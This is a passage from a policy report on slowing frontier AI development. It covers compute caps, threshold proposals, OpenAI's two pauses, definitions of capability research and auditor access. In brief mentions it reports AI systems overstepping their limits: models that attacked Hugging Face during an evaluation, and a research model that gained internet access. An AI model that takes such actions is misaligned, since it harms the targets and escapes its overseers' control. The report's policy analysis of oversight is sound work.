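software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Cutting compute from 66% to 20% is a 70% reduction. With the same researchers, it multiplies the rate of progress by (20/66)^0.45, or about 0.58, so progress slows by 42%. If AI agents do nearly all the research, the cut also reduces labor, because the agents run on the same chips. If labor and compute both fall by 70%, the rate of progress also falls by 70%. On this model, a compute cap becomes more effective as AI takes over the research.

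*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives a reason to expect the effect of a fixed share to fade. In its model, AI's abilities grow at a rate proportional to the growth rate of compute. A cut from 66% to 20% would therefore set progress back once, and growth in abilities would later return to its old rate as the company bought more chips. The model assumes that AI cannot keep accelerating through better software alone. If that assumption is wrong, progress could speed up even if the number of chips stayed fixed.

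### Acting only past a threshold

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, would slow automated AI research only if a company crossed a threshold that has yet to be set. The government would first work out which kinds of this research are likely to cause severe harm, and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move compute and staff from that research to helping more people use existing AI, or to making automated research safer, including by strengthening society's defenses.

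IFP argues that people who disagree about how much AI can speed up research might still agree on a threshold, since those who expect little acceleration would not expect anyone to reach it. It also thinks progress under such a rule could still be much faster than today. The proposal is therefore easier to accept than an immediate cut to 20%, but less definite, because IFP doesn't say where the thresholds should be, or whether they should depend on the speed of research or on the abilities it produces.

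The data that IFP cites show how hard it would be to tell whether a company had crossed a threshold based on the speed of progress. Anthropic's own tests suggested that AI progress had sped up with its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speedup as of August 2026. Such a threshold might therefore have been crossed by one measure and not by the other.

### OpenAI's two pauses

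OpenAI has twice stopped part of its own development. On 18 August, it explained the first pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It cited the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety rules. At that level, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help.

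OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. Some of that work had resumed by the time of the announcement, according to Liu's (刘, 2026) *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*. The largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller training runs and tests continued so that OpenAI could study the models and check its safeguards. Cailian Press (财联社), in *OpenAI又宣布“暂缓前沿模型训练”？* (2026), adds that any work involving Astra or a more advanced model had to move to the strictest safeguards before continuing.

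That last condition is a small capability-relative pause, with Astra as the reference model. A company can apply such a rule more easily than a legal system can, because its managers know every model the company has and can settle doubtful cases without a trial.

The second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, it followed an incident in which a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped both training and evaluation of its most capable models, so this pause was defined by capability, whereas the August pause had been defined mainly by a training method and the models' intended release. Including evaluation made sense because the models that attacked Hugging Face did so during an evaluation. Frontier training now runs without live internet access.

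In both cases OpenAI chose the boundaries and decided when to resume. Liu reports that some people online asked what evidence outsiders would ever see that the August safeguards were working. Others suspected that companies might start using safety as an excuse for disappointing training runs. Outsiders could not easily tell such an excuse from a real safety concern.

### Capability or safety research?

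Any rule that restricts capability research has to define capability research. Suppose Model X's developer finds a way to make X detect errors in its own reasoning. X becomes less likely to mislead a doctor, but it also gets better at writing software, including software for cyberattacks.

Dean and Larsen would count any work that improves capabilities at all as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, likewise accept that their definition will count some harmless work, because they consider it worse to miss work that speeds up AI. They would mostly ignore projects that use little compute. They note that a regulator could avoid having to decide which work counts by counting everything an AI company does, but that would leave no room for safety research.

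Counting doubtful cases as capability research is a sensible default for a slowdown, since a company can still do the work within its allowance. But it discourages research on methods that make models both safer and more capable, which may include some of the most useful safety work. The August proposal's publication rule avoids this problem by letting companies do such work openly. Other work is clearly safety work, such as monitoring models for signs of an attack, which OpenAI estimates takes about 20% as much compute as the activity being monitored.

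### Access to the company's records

A regulator can test a model already on sale without its developer's help, but only someone inside the company can see how its chips are being used. Lifland argues that nearly every rule short of switching the chips off requires this inside access. Even a 14-day waiting period requires an auditor to confirm that the new model is not doing research anywhere and that the company has accounted for all its chips.

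In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) objects that limits on compute and other resources seem fairly easy to game. Leicht would use them as one of three tools, along with safety standards that a company must meet before continuing and limits on how much progress it may make at a time.

Supporters reply that close access is already becoming normal. At Anthropic, METR has had access similar to an employee's, and Amodei wants to require every frontier company to give such access. Dean and Larsen would put the accounts in financial disclosures or another channel where false figures carry real penalties, so that executives have a strong reason to check them. The AI Futures Project would add interviews with potential whistleblowers, and suggests using AI auditors to protect trade secrets, because a company can wipe an AI's memory after the audit.

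These measures seem adequate for a few American companies under one government. An agreement with China would need stronger evidence, such as data from devices that monitor the traffic between chips. IFP recommends that government and industry build a data center whose activity outsiders can fully verify, but the technology may not be ready in time for an emergency.

### What customers can still do

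AI can still become more capable after compute is moved to customers. In Dean and Larsen's example, customers get 2.7 times as much compute as before, though the company buys no new chips. They can use it to run Model X for longer, build teams of agents or combine X with other models, and the results may be more powerful than X was when the rule began.

Some of those customers may also do AI research. An outside company could use X to generate training data and sell it to X's developer. The AI Futures Project would therefore bar frontier companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data. These bans would protect the limit on frontier companies, but they wouldn't stop a start-up from using X to build its own model.

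IFP sees wider use mostly as a benefit, because it spreads the gains from AI and helps people prepare for more capable systems. That is a good reply if the main danger comes from future models that improve faster than anyone can supervise them, but a poor one if Model X can already help criminals break into hospital computers, because the rule would give those criminals more computing power too. The government would then have to restrict Model X itself, which would require a test of what it can do.
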